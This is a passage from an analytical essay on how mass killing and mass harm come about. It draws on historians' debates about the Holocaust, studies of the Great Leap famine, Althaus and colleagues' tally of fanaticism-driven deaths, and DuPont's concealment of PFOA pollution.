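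Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, draws his explanation from a routine speech given in February 1934. Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the agriculture ministry, said that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he intended to achieve, so everyone had a duty "to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who made mistakes would notice soon enough, but anyone who got it right could expect sudden legal confirmation of his work.

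The Holocaust began with a distant and rather vague goal. Hitler wanted a racially pure Germany without Jews and an empire in the east, but left the means open. He was also hard to reach. In October 1938 the head of his chancellery had to beg for an appointment, almost seven weeks after last reporting to him in detail. A former adjutant recalled that Hitler thought many things sorted themselves out if left alone.

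Officials filled the gap with proposals. Their responsibilities overlapped, and power depended more on Hitler's favour than on formal position, so an official with a successful proposal could win jurisdiction from a rival. The Madagascar plan started with a junior official at the Foreign Office, and as soon as Heydrich heard of it, he wrote to the foreign minister to claim jurisdiction. Browning observes that nobody could outdo a rival in this contest by suggesting moderation.

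Hitler then approved some proposals, rejected some and let others go ahead. The next round of proposals built on what he had approved, and each measure created a new problem for someone. For example, officials who had forced Jews into ghettos soon complained that the ghettos were overcrowded and that the people in them had to be fed.

The regional party bosses in conquered Poland worked this way. Hitler told them he asked only that their territories be completely German after ten years, and Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser competed to do it fastest. By May 1942 Greiser had recommended killing 100,000 Jews and was also proposing to kill 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. When colleagues suggested asking Hitler about the Poles, Greiser thought it unnecessary, because Hitler had already told him to proceed with the Jews according to his own judgement. But others objected to the plan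 for the Poles over secrecy and unrest, so the most extreme proposals weren't adopted automatically.

The same process worked much faster in the Soviet Union. On 16 July 1941 Hitler told a meeting of Nazi leaders that Germany would turn the conquered land into a "Garden of Eden" and should shoot anyone who even looked askance. He gave no explicit order about Jews. About 3,000 men of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the mobile killing squads, were then shooting mainly Jewish men. Himmler sent nearly 19,000 more SS men and police, authorised local auxiliary units, and travelled along the front urging his commanders on. By mid-August the SS Cavalry Brigade had killed some 25,000 Jews in two weeks. Another commander's units shot 23,600 people in three days at Kamenets-Podolsk after Himmler rebuked him. There was still no single order to kill women and children, and officers learned of the new policy at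 different times, largely by word of mouth.

The Colombian army had a schedule of payments for dead guerrillas. Hitler needed no schedule, because ambitious men were guessing what he wanted and he rewarded good guesses. People who were after money or revenge also helped to bring about his aims, and they did not need to share them. Kershaw's examples include a shopkeeper who questions a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to ruin him, and a citizen who settles a quarrel by denouncing a neighbour to the secret police.

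Most historians now combine the two explanations. Bessel wrote in 2003 that most serious historians of the regime were to some extent both intentionalists and functionalists. They still disagree about how much to attribute to the central leadership. Studies based on archives that opened after the Soviet collapse found local reasons for murder in many places, such as food shortages and road-building programmes in Galicia. But officials in other occupied countries have faced food shortages without murdering a minority, so these officials must already have learned to see Jews as the people to get rid of. Kershaw argues in *Hitler's role in the "Final Solution"* (2006) that they learned this partly from Hitler's 1939 prophecy, because the Nazi leaders who directed the genocide kept quoting it and used it as a guideline for action.

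### Five hundred policemen from Hamburg

Thousands of people still had to do the killing. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg. They were mostly working-class, averaged 39 years old, and had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Browning worked from statements that 210 of them gave to West German prosecutors, mainly in the 1960s.

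On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of his unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, outside the Polish village of Józefów. In tears, he told them that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people, and he offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped out. More asked to stop once the shooting had begun, or slipped away, but the historian Christopher Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads kept going until they had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

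Browning gives most weight to conformity. A man who stepped out could not expect to save anyone, because somebody else would do the shooting, and he left his comrades with more of a horrible job. Those who refused usually said they were too weak for it, which avoided implying that the others were doing wrong. One officer, Heinz Buchmann, refused outright and got a transfer home. He later explained that he had a prosperous business in Hamburg and didn't need promotion, while the company commanders were young career policemen who wanted to advance. General Salgado, who didn't need promotion either, behaved in much the same way in Colombia.

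The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from the same statements. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) he argued that the policemen killed because they believed killing Jews was right, and that most Germans of the time would have done the same. He pointed to cruelty nobody had ordered, to photographs the men took as souvenirs, and to a captain who brought his pregnant wife to watch the men clear a ghetto. He also objected that conformity could explain the killing only if the group already approved of it. If most of the men had been horrified, peer pressure would have favoured refusing to take part.

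This is a good objection, and Browning's account does need the men to have been somewhat willing already to treat Jews as people to whom they owed no moral obligations. Goldhagen's own method is weaker. He set aside the men's self-serving statements unless something else confirmed them, which is sensible with murder suspects but also removes most of the evidence that anyone was reluctant. The battalion also included about a dozen men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in the German political culture that Goldhagen blames. The limited evidence suggests that they behaved like the others. Mommsen rejected Goldhagen's argument as too deterministic.

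The two authors do agree that nobody forced these men to kill. Browning notes that in decades of trials no defence lawyer could document a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

### Eichmann in court and in Argentina

The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended Eichmann's trial in 1961. She had expected a monster but found a man who talked in clichés, seemed to have no motive beyond his own advancement and, she thought, had never really considered what he was doing. She called this the "banality of evil" in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), and Mommsen later defended her view in his foreword to the German edition. If she was right, Eichmann could be a central organiser of the genocide without sharing its aim.

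Hannah Arendt was probably wrong about Eichmann himself. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth examined what he wrote and said in Argentina in the 1950s, when he was hiding among other Nazis and expected no trial. Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, recorded long interviews with him in 1957. Eichmann described himself as a cautious bureaucrat but also as a fanatical fighter for his people. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million of the Jews they had counted, and that his only regret was that they had not.

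Eichmann may have exaggerated in Argentina, where he had an audience to impress. But he had a stronger reason to lie in Jerusalem, and Browning's reply to Broszat shows that he did. In an account that *Life* magazine published in 1960, Eichmann called Höss an excellent comrade and said he had visited Auschwitz repeatedly. After Israeli police read him passages from Höss's memoirs, he claimed that he had not gone there until 1942, and he told his lawyer that he had to prove Höss the "archliar".

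Arendt may still have been right about other officials. Some were careerists, and careerism is among the many motives Mommsen lists. But Eichmann is a poor example of a careerist, since he was committed as well as ambitious. His organisation promoted people for zeal against Jews, so an observer often could not have told the two motives apart, and perhaps the man himself could not have either.

### Were Milgram's volunteers only obeying?

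Psychologists tried to test the claim that ordinary people will do terrible things under orders. In 1961 Stanley Milgram of Yale University recruited local men for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the basic version the actor sat in the next room, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts to make him continue. Of 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts.

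Milgram concluded that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Obedience varied widely across versions of his experiment. When two supposed fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only read out the questions, 37 of 40 did.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think obedience is the wrong word for this. The first prompts asked the volunteer to continue for the sake of the experiment, while the fourth ordered him to continue, saying he had no other choice. In a partial repetition of the study that Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody continued after hearing the fourth prompt. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), whose title borrows Kershaw's phrase, Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's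 versions and judge how far each would make a volunteer identify with the scientist or with the victim. More of Milgram's men had gone to the end in the versions that readers judged more likely to make volunteers identify with the scientist rather than the victim. Reicher, Haslam and Smith infer that people continued because they believed in the scientific project and wanted to help it succeed.

Readers' guesses are indirect evidence about what volunteers felt fifty years earlier. Haslam and Reicher also cite the many participants who later told Milgram they were glad to have helped, but by then he had assured them that nobody was hurt and the research was valuable. Some volunteers probably suspected the shocks were fake. Still, simple obedience explains what Battalion 101 did even less well than it explains what people did in the laboratory. Milgram's experimenter told people they had to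 go on, whereas Trapp told his men they could opt out, and only about a dozen did so before the shooting began.

People can identify with a cause without sharing its final aim. One of Milgram's volunteers could care about science and not want to hurt anybody, and a policeman could feel loyal to Germany and his comrades even if he had never wished for a Europe without Jews. So Haslam and Reicher's account allows for many participants who were willing, and even proud of their work, but would never have proposed the genocide.

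### Replacing the shooter, the official and the leader

Replacing any one shooter would have changed almost nothing. The battalion excused those who stepped out at Józefów and carried out the massacre without them. Most of the men also do poorly on the obstacle test. Some stopped shooting when no officer was watching, although others volunteered for later hunts for Jews in hiding. Their superiors treated the distress of the rest as a practical problem and worked around it. In later massacres they gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, and the policemen increasingly cleared ghettos and loaded trains to Treblinka, where others did the killing.

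Eichmann was also replaceable, because Heydrich's office had other ambitious men who could have run the deportations. But he worked to get round obstacles. In July 1944 Miklós Horthy, the ruler of Hungary, stopped the deportations from his country and had one train sent back. Eichmann's office detained the leaders of Budapest's Jewish council for a day so that they couldn't warn Horthy, and deported the prisoners from that train anyway. That autumn, when there were no trains, Eichmann organised marches towards Austria. A less committed man might have used Horthy's ban as an excuse to stop, and some of those people might have lived. So even where incentives can supply a replacement, the number of victims may depend on whether he believes in the work.

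The replacement test gives a different result for Hitler. Kershaw told Rees "no Hitler no Holocaust", but he added that Hitler was necessary, not sufficient. Mommsen thought that without the Nazis, an authoritarian conservative government would still have restricted Jews' civil rights. That would have been persecution, but far short of extermination. He also believed that the extermination would have stopped if the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had succeeded, even though many of them were antisemites. According to Fleming, Himmler halted the killing in the last days of the war while Hitler was still demanding its completion. We can't tell from this what Göring, the official heir, would have done in 1941, but no known rival had made the Jews as central to his view of the world as Hitler had.

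The obstacle test shows when the aim changed. Until the autumn of 1941, each blocked expulsion led to another plan for expulsion, so the process was reliably directed at a Europe without Jews. When Spain then offered to take 2,000 Jews away, Heydrich's office refused. From that point expelling the Jews was no longer enough, and the regime went on killing them against its own economic interests.

So the Holocaust needed a goal at the top, which rivalry and ambition below turned into policy, but it did not need a master plan or a large number of people who had wanted it from the start. The rivalry was for the leader's favour and had no direction of its own, so if he had been obsessed with motorways instead, the same ambitious men would have brought him plans for those.

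## Were the deadliest events of the last two centuries intended?

Finding out what usually causes mass death requires looking at many cases, not just the Holocaust. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68 per cent, and Althaus and his co-authors judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. These eight include the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought the Chinese empire in the 1850s and 1860s, and mass killings under Stalin, Hitler and Mao. The other two are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between great powers.

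### Which deaths the list leaves out

Althaus and colleagues define fanaticism as absolute certainty combined with a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them" and a willingness to use any means. They classified every event with more than 500,000 deaths, counting it as fanatical if they judged totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism to be one of its few most important causes. They warn that they are not historians and are unsure about many of these judgements. The events killed 253 million people in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of those deaths (69 per cent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million, which leaves 39 million in neither group.

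Several debatable choices make little difference. The list splits the Second World War into three entries, but if it were counted as one, that war, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao would still account for well over 100 million deaths. Adjusting for the smaller world population of the early nineteenth century would probably put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduce the eight fanatical cases to seven. The death tolls for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (a Muslim uprising in north-western China) and the Congo include deaths from hunger and disease, because few records separate them from killings. The authors think violence directly caused about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

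A much bigger choice was to include only intentional mass killing. That rule excludes pandemics, the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed roughly 30 million. Drought began the Indian famines, and colonial rule and laissez-faire economics made them worse. The rule keeps the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse to destroy independence movements. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades, with over 15 million deaths each, are missing because most of those people died before 1800. Farmed animals are also missing, for what Althaus and colleagues call methodological and pragmatic reasons.

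Selecting only intentional killings doesn't guarantee the finding that fanatics did most of the killing, because people also kill deliberately for land, money and power. But because such a list excludes unintended events, it can't show whether the deadliest events were intended.

Even an event on the list can consist almost entirely of intended killings without anyone having intended the event as a whole. Soldiers in the First World War meant to kill the men in the opposite trench, and their generals planned for it, but it is hard to find anyone in July 1914 who wanted four years of slaughter.

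### The famine after the Great Leap Forward

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. By then the government had moved the peasants into collectives, banned private grain stores and markets, and stopped people from leaving their villages. If a village ran out of food, its people could not buy more or leave to find it. China's death rate rose from 12.1 per thousand in 1954–58 to 25.54 in 1960, according to *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* (2026). Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

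The harvest fell sharply in 1959, while the state took more. *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (2026) puts the state's net share of the grain at about 17 per cent in the early 1950s and 28 per cent in 1959, when planners failed to lower their targets in time. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that even this can't explain the famine. By their estimate, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its share, almost three times what people needed to stay alive. So some villages must have had far less than the average. They also found that death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years.

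A simplified example illustrates their explanation. Two regions each need 80 units of grain. One expects to harvest 120 and the other 90, so the state plans to take 40 and 10. Bad weather then leaves both harvests 20 per cent below expectation, but the state still takes the planned amounts.

| | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 120 | 90 |
| Amount the state takes | 40 | 10 |
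| Actual harvest | 96 | 72 |
| Left to eat (need: 80) | 56 | 62 |

The fertile region still grows more, but its people starve worse. The state takes a fixed amount, the expected surplus, so the farmers bear the whole loss, and a 20 per cent loss is larger where the harvest is larger. If a region needs N, expects to harvest E and falls short by a fraction s, it has (1 − s)E − (E − N) left, which simplifies to N − sE. The two regions together grew 168 and needed 160, so nobody in this example had to go hungry. The state took 50, but it could have taken 16 from the fertile region, sent 8 of it to the poorer one and kept 8 for the cities.

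The real system worked much like this. Officials needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier. About seven men on a committee in Beijing made nearly all the decisions. Meng and colleagues point out that rigid quotas also helped the government, because local leaders couldn't keep extra grain by reporting a bad harvest. They estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

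They also tested whether political zeal explains the pattern, using measures such as how many people ate in communal dining halls and how severely the party had purged its critics. Zeal explained very little of the difference between provinces. A one-standard-deviation increase in productivity went with an increase of about 0.5 standard deviations in famine mortality, compared with only 0.02 for their combined measure of zeal. More productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

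Other researchers put more weight on what officials had to gain or fear. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain and that the excess death rate in their provinces was about 1.1 per thousand higher. They wrote that rank alone could explain almost 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

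The evidence for a parallel with Colombia's colonels is shaky. In 2023 the journal that had published the article warned in an *Expression of Concern* that errors may make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available. Kung had returned to the subject in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), which compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in grain procurement between these officials was three times the average difference between the two groups. But the editors' notice lists this later article among the places where the errors are discussed, so the 2014 result isn't a straightforward confirmation of the earlier findings.

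*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses evidence from about 1,400 counties to study the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies, many of them government employees. In counties with more victims, officials afterwards exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died in the famine. To check whether the purge caused this, the paper compares counties by when the Communists captured them in the civil war. Counties captured slightly later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality.

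The state claimed 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus, so frightened officials who had reported imaginary surpluses had to deliver most of that amount in real grain. Some accused farmers of hiding food, ransacked their homes and cut off their rations. He and Wu also think that farmers were left with less than they needed to survive, which is hard to reconcile with the calorie estimates of Meng and colleagues. The two papers are more consistent on the causes. Rigid quotas do more damage when false reports have pushed them up. A comparison of fewer than twenty provinces could also easily miss an effect that shows up across 1,400 counties.

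Mao apparently did not intend these deaths. In 1957 he had warned party members not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned of a possible famine, but the other leaders did not act on his warning and the autumn procurement went ahead. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. The leaders in Beijing were at least negligent. Officials who searched starving families' houses for grain had surely gone further and accepted that people would die.

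The deaths stopped once the government brought in grain and reversed its policies, and nobody looked for another way to cause them. In 1962 the death rate was back to 10.3 per thousand. Mao still mattered by the replacement test, because the Great Leap would probably not have happened under a different leader. He had bypassed the central planners, and he used fabricated harvest figures to silence colleagues who opposed his plan. So this catastrophe also depended on one man's goal, although he was trying to increase grain and steel production rather than to kill people.

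This makes the famine an awkward case for Althaus and colleagues. Elsewhere in their essay, they describe the Great Leap as ideologically driven and use it to show how dogma leads to bad decisions. Putting the famine back on the list would strengthen the case against fanaticism but weaken the idea that the worst events are those in which people want others dead.

### Rubber and slaves

Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908 and never went there. When the pneumatic tyre created a rubber boom, his officials and the companies working under him gave villages quotas of wild rubber to collect. The agents in charge earned bonuses on the rubber they brought in. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered the rubber, and shot people in villages that fell short. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, to show that the soldier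 hadn't wasted it on hunting. Some soldiers who had gone hunting cut hands off living people to account for the cartridges.

The soldiers intended many of the killings. Leopold wanted rubber, and killing villagers left fewer people to collect it. But an agent who expected to go home in a few years gained little by keeping people alive to work after he had left. French companies across the river took hostages and forced people to collect rubber in much the same way, which suggests that replacing Leopold with another owner might not have saved many lives. But Leopold actively defended his rule, paying for a propaganda campaign when missionaries and journalists exposed what was happening.

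Nobody counted the Congo's population beforehand, so estimates of the death toll vary widely, with some as high as ten million. Hunger and disease probably killed most of the victims. Althaus and colleagues include such deaths partly because it was foreseeable that people would die after soldiers cut off their hands. That is reasonable, but foreseeability is a looser standard than intention. Peng foresaw famine in China, so if foreseeability is enough for the Congo, at least the Chinese deaths after his warning should count as well.

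The Atlantic slave trade was also a business. Ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa, and about 1.8 million of them died at sea. A total of more than 15 million deaths must therefore include many people who died on land, for example during capture or on the march to the coast. Traders wanted their captives alive so they could sell them, but this protected a captive only as long as keeping him alive cost less than his sale price.

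Insurance could remove even that protection. In 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a ship owned by a Liverpool syndicate, threw about 130 Africans overboard. The owners claimed £30 for each of them, arguing that the ship was running out of water and that the crew had sacrificed part of the cargo to save the rest. Insurers normally paid for cargo lost in that way but not for slaves who died of illness, so the policy, much like the Colombian rewards, made some people worth more dead than alive. A jury found for the owners, although a higher court later ordered a new trial.

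Britain banned its subjects from the slave trade in 1807, but other traders kept shipping people, mainly to Brazil and Cuba. Ships took nearly four million people from Africa after 1800. Traders were very good at getting round obstacles to selling slaves, and their trade caused deaths wherever they took it.

### Counting again

The table adds these cases to the 253 million deaths in events that killed more than 500,000 people. It uses 27.5 million deaths for British India, the middle of the range, and 30 million for the Great Leap Forward. It places about 5 million of the Atlantic slave trade's 15 million deaths after 1800, on the assumption that deaths were spread over time in the same way as voyages. It omits the nineteenth-century Arab slave trade for lack of a figure.

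| Events included | Deaths (millions) | Fanatical share if the Great Leap counts as fanatical | Fanatical share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional killings only | 253 | 69% | 69% |
| Plus British India and the Great Leap | 311 | 66% | 56% |
| Plus the Atlantic slave trade since 1800 | 316 | 65% | 55% |

Fanaticism still accounts for most of the deaths, but the ranking changes more easily. If the famines in British India are counted as one event, they and the Great Leap both enter the top ten and replace two other events. In the worst case for Althaus and colleagues, both replaced events are fanatical, and the number of fanatical cases falls from eight to six, or to seven if the Great Leap counts as fanatical.

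The share of intended deaths falls from 100 per cent to about 80 per cent, and it would fall much further if the list included every famine and epidemic. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compiled a list roughly that broad for *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia, going back to antiquity, and kept those that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity. Of these 85 catastrophes, 33 were wars and 28 were famines. His stricter list, limited to events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade, has 17 entries: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

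These counts bear on a different question, because some famines and epidemics would have occurred whatever anyone did. Steinhardt also warns that most of these disasters had several causes. Hunger helped to start the Taiping Rebellion, for example, and many of its deaths were from hunger or disease. Any rule that puts a disaster's whole death toll under one heading is therefore misleading.

Counting farmed animals would completely change the totals. People kill hundreds of billions of them a year, by the essay's figure. At 200 billion a year, these deaths would match the 266 million human deaths on the list since 1800 in about twelve hours. The killing is deliberate, but hardly anyone does it out of hatred, so fanaticism would account for almost none of the total. Few people would count a chicken's death equally with a human's, but even if one human death counted as much as a thousand animal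 deaths, farming would overtake the whole list in less than two years. Althaus and colleagues say this is arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

### How ideology moves people who don't believe in it

Fanaticism can drive an event even if most of the killers are not fanatics. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, thinks scholars on both sides have missed this. Some look for "true believers" among the killers and conclude that ideology was decisive. Others find careerists, conformists and men who wanted loot, and conclude that ideology hardly mattered.

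Leader Maynard thinks ideology works in two ways. People can *internalise* it, often half-heartedly, and many perpetrators have only recently come to accept its justifications for extreme violence. It can also influence them *structurally*, once it has become part of the rules and habits of the organisations around them. An official who privately thinks the party's claims are nonsense may still act on them because his superiors will punish him if he doesn't. Peer pressure or ambition may motivate him, but the ideology determines what his peers and superiors want. Leader Maynard calls this mixture of belief, norms and institutions an "ideological infrastructure".

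China's county officials fit this description well. The purge frightened those who remained into acting like zealots, and He and Wu found little sign that it had replaced moderates with real zealots. The officials reported miraculous harvests because Mao wanted to hear about them. Under a leader who cared about infant mortality, they might have invented those figures instead, and far fewer people would have starved.

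Leader Maynard uses the Ottoman Empire's genocide of the Armenians in 1915–17 to argue that circumstances alone are not enough. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the war. But other European empires had similar fears about their own minorities and did not try to annihilate them. He thinks the Ottoman leaders' ideas about the Armenians made the difference. This comparison resembles a replacement test that replaces the ideas instead of the person, although the empires also differed in other ways.

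He disagrees with Althaus and colleagues about which ideas are dangerous. They emphasise visions of a purified world, while he thinks mass killing draws mainly on ordinary ideas about security, such as threats, crimes, duty and military necessity, which hardliners push to extremes. One of his four main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities. Britain and the United States were democracies and don't fit the description of fanaticism well, yet they carried out a large, systematic campaign against civilians. Democracies still account for less than 3 per cent of the deaths in the tally, but the bombing means that the absence of fanatics is a weaker safeguard than the tally suggests.

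Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, also treats killing as a means, in this case to gain territory. In his model, a shared identity makes people more willing to commit atrocities for that purpose. His data for 1800 to 2020 show a correlation between mass atrocities and religion, ethnicity and political ideology, but this can't show how many killers would have wanted their victims dead if no land had been at stake.

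### Do intended deaths predict the future?

Althaus and colleagues leave out unintended deaths because they want to know which past harms best predict future ones, not because those deaths matter less. They think intended deaths reveal much more about people's *terminal preferences*, the things people want for their own sake, than deaths from disease or a failed harvest do.

They expect these preferences to matter more as technology improves. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800 because people learned to prevent them. A civilisation with far better technology could prevent nearly every harm it didn't want, so the remaining harms would be those that somebody powerful intended. One of them wrote in a reply to readers that the values of whoever holds power matter most. They therefore fear a fanatical ruler with obedient AI more than another accidental famine.

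This has some support, since Steinhardt counts nine catastrophic famines in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second. But intended deaths are weak evidence of terminal preferences. The *Zong*'s crew killed for insurance money and Leopold's soldiers killed for rubber. Leader Maynard describes mass killing in general as a strategy against enemies, who are often imaginary. A strategy depends on beliefs as well as desires, so someone who kills because of a false belief might stop if he learned the truth. Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics refuse to learn it, which is plausible for Hitler but less so for the many who followed him for reasons other than fanaticism.

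Unintended harm also reflects people's preferences. Factory farming shows that a great many people will tolerate enormous suffering to get cheap meat, and better technology has so far let them produce more of it. But people who merely tolerate suffering would usually accept a substitute, so equally cheap meat made without animals might satisfy almost everyone. No such substitute exists for a person who wants his enemies to suffer. Somebody still has to develop the meat substitute, though, and sell it at a price that competes with the farms.

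The Great Leap raises a harder problem, because greater control made that famine worse. The Chinese state had just acquired the power to decide what nearly every peasant grew and ate. Peasants free to store grain, sell it or move away would have had some protection against a mistake in Beijing. The state had taken over protecting them without the information to do it. Althaus and colleagues could say that such blunders belong to an early stage, and that a civilisation with superintelligent machines would know how much grain it had. They may well be right about grain, but such a civilisation may not know everything else it would need to know to protect people.

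Knowledge and power are still not enough to prevent harm if many parties hold them, as with the hundred firms around the lake. Better machinery would only have let those firms pollute faster. They needed a way to hold one another to a limit on pollution, and new technology might make that easier or harder.

So the argument assumes that some agent, or a group able to keep its agreements, will be in control. People who fear competition more than fanaticism doubt this. Althaus and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote, saying that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will largely shape terminal preferences. If rivals who care about anything besides winning keep losing power, competition will determine which values eventually prevail, and a record of what Hitler or Mao wanted will be a poor guide to those values.

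## How do companies come to cause mass harm?

Few executives want to poison their neighbours or kill their customers. When a company does so anyway, some of its managers may have done something close to weighing lives against profits and choosing the profits, as people tend to assume. Others get used to a danger in small steps, each of which looks reasonable, until they stop seeing it as a danger.

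### DuPont's choice in 1984

The American chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. From 1951 to 2013, its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and the chemical reached the drinking water of nearby towns. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstruct what the company knew from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

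By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

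In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of the company's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

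Shapira and Zingales calculate what each option was worth to DuPont in 1984. Stopping would have cost about $1.1 billion in lost profits. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total after discounting (counting later payments for less, because money invested today grows). DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines and settlements, mostly decades later. Discounted at 9.8 per cent a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, the largest payment, $670 million in 2017, comes to 670/1.098<sup>33</sup>, or about $31 million. All the payments together come to about $100 million.

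If p is the chance of getting caught, continuing to pollute costs the company 100p on average, while the incinerator costs 19 for certain. Polluting is therefore cheaper whenever p is below 0.19.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty ($ million) | Incinerator ($ million) | Cheaper for DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 19 | Polluting |
| 19% | 19 | 19 | No difference |
| 50% | 50 | 19 | Incinerator |

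This comparison leaves out the neighbours' illnesses. Shapira and Zingales put their cost at $369 million, nearly twenty times the price of the incinerator, and that counts only six diseases among 70,000 people. DuPont was in much the same position as the firms in the safeguard example whose pollution flows downriver to a town, but it had less of an excuse, because it could have paid for the incinerator without being ruined by competitors. Its executives thought that giving up PFOA would put $100–200 million a year in profits at risk, and running the incinerator would have cost at most 1 per cent of that.

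Shapira and Zingales can't establish whether the executives thought their chance of getting caught was below 19 per cent, but they point out how much bad luck it took to expose the company. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died, found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies, so he knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's lawyer had written candid emails without realising that opponents could get hold of them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Instead of sharing out the settlement money in the usual way, Bilott's team offered residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 people took part. Scientists used the results to link PFOA to six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had an even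 chance, the chance of all four was 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 per cent.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any detailed chain of events seems unlikely in hindsight, and someone might have exposed DuPont in another way. The industry as a whole provides better evidence that companies in 1984 could reasonably expect to keep a secret. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered leniency to chemical companies that admitted to risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

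But Shapira and Zingales did this calculation themselves, and they cite no document in which an executive did it. They concede that the documents don't clearly show a conscious decision to harm people. The memo of the 1984 meeting left out key findings and recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Some of those present may have believed it. But people at DuPont also called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", which makes it hard to believe that nobody foresaw serious harm.

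### Why nothing stopped DuPont

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation are supposed to back one another up, but here all three failed together because they depended on information that DuPont had and outsiders lacked. Victims can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. Under a 1976 law that DuPont had helped shape, the EPA could restrict a chemical already in use only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturers.

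Reputational penalties were no more effective. By the time journalists began to pay serious attention in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the press didn't connect the other ten with the pollution. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and people at the Tennants' church shunned them for suing the biggest employer in town.

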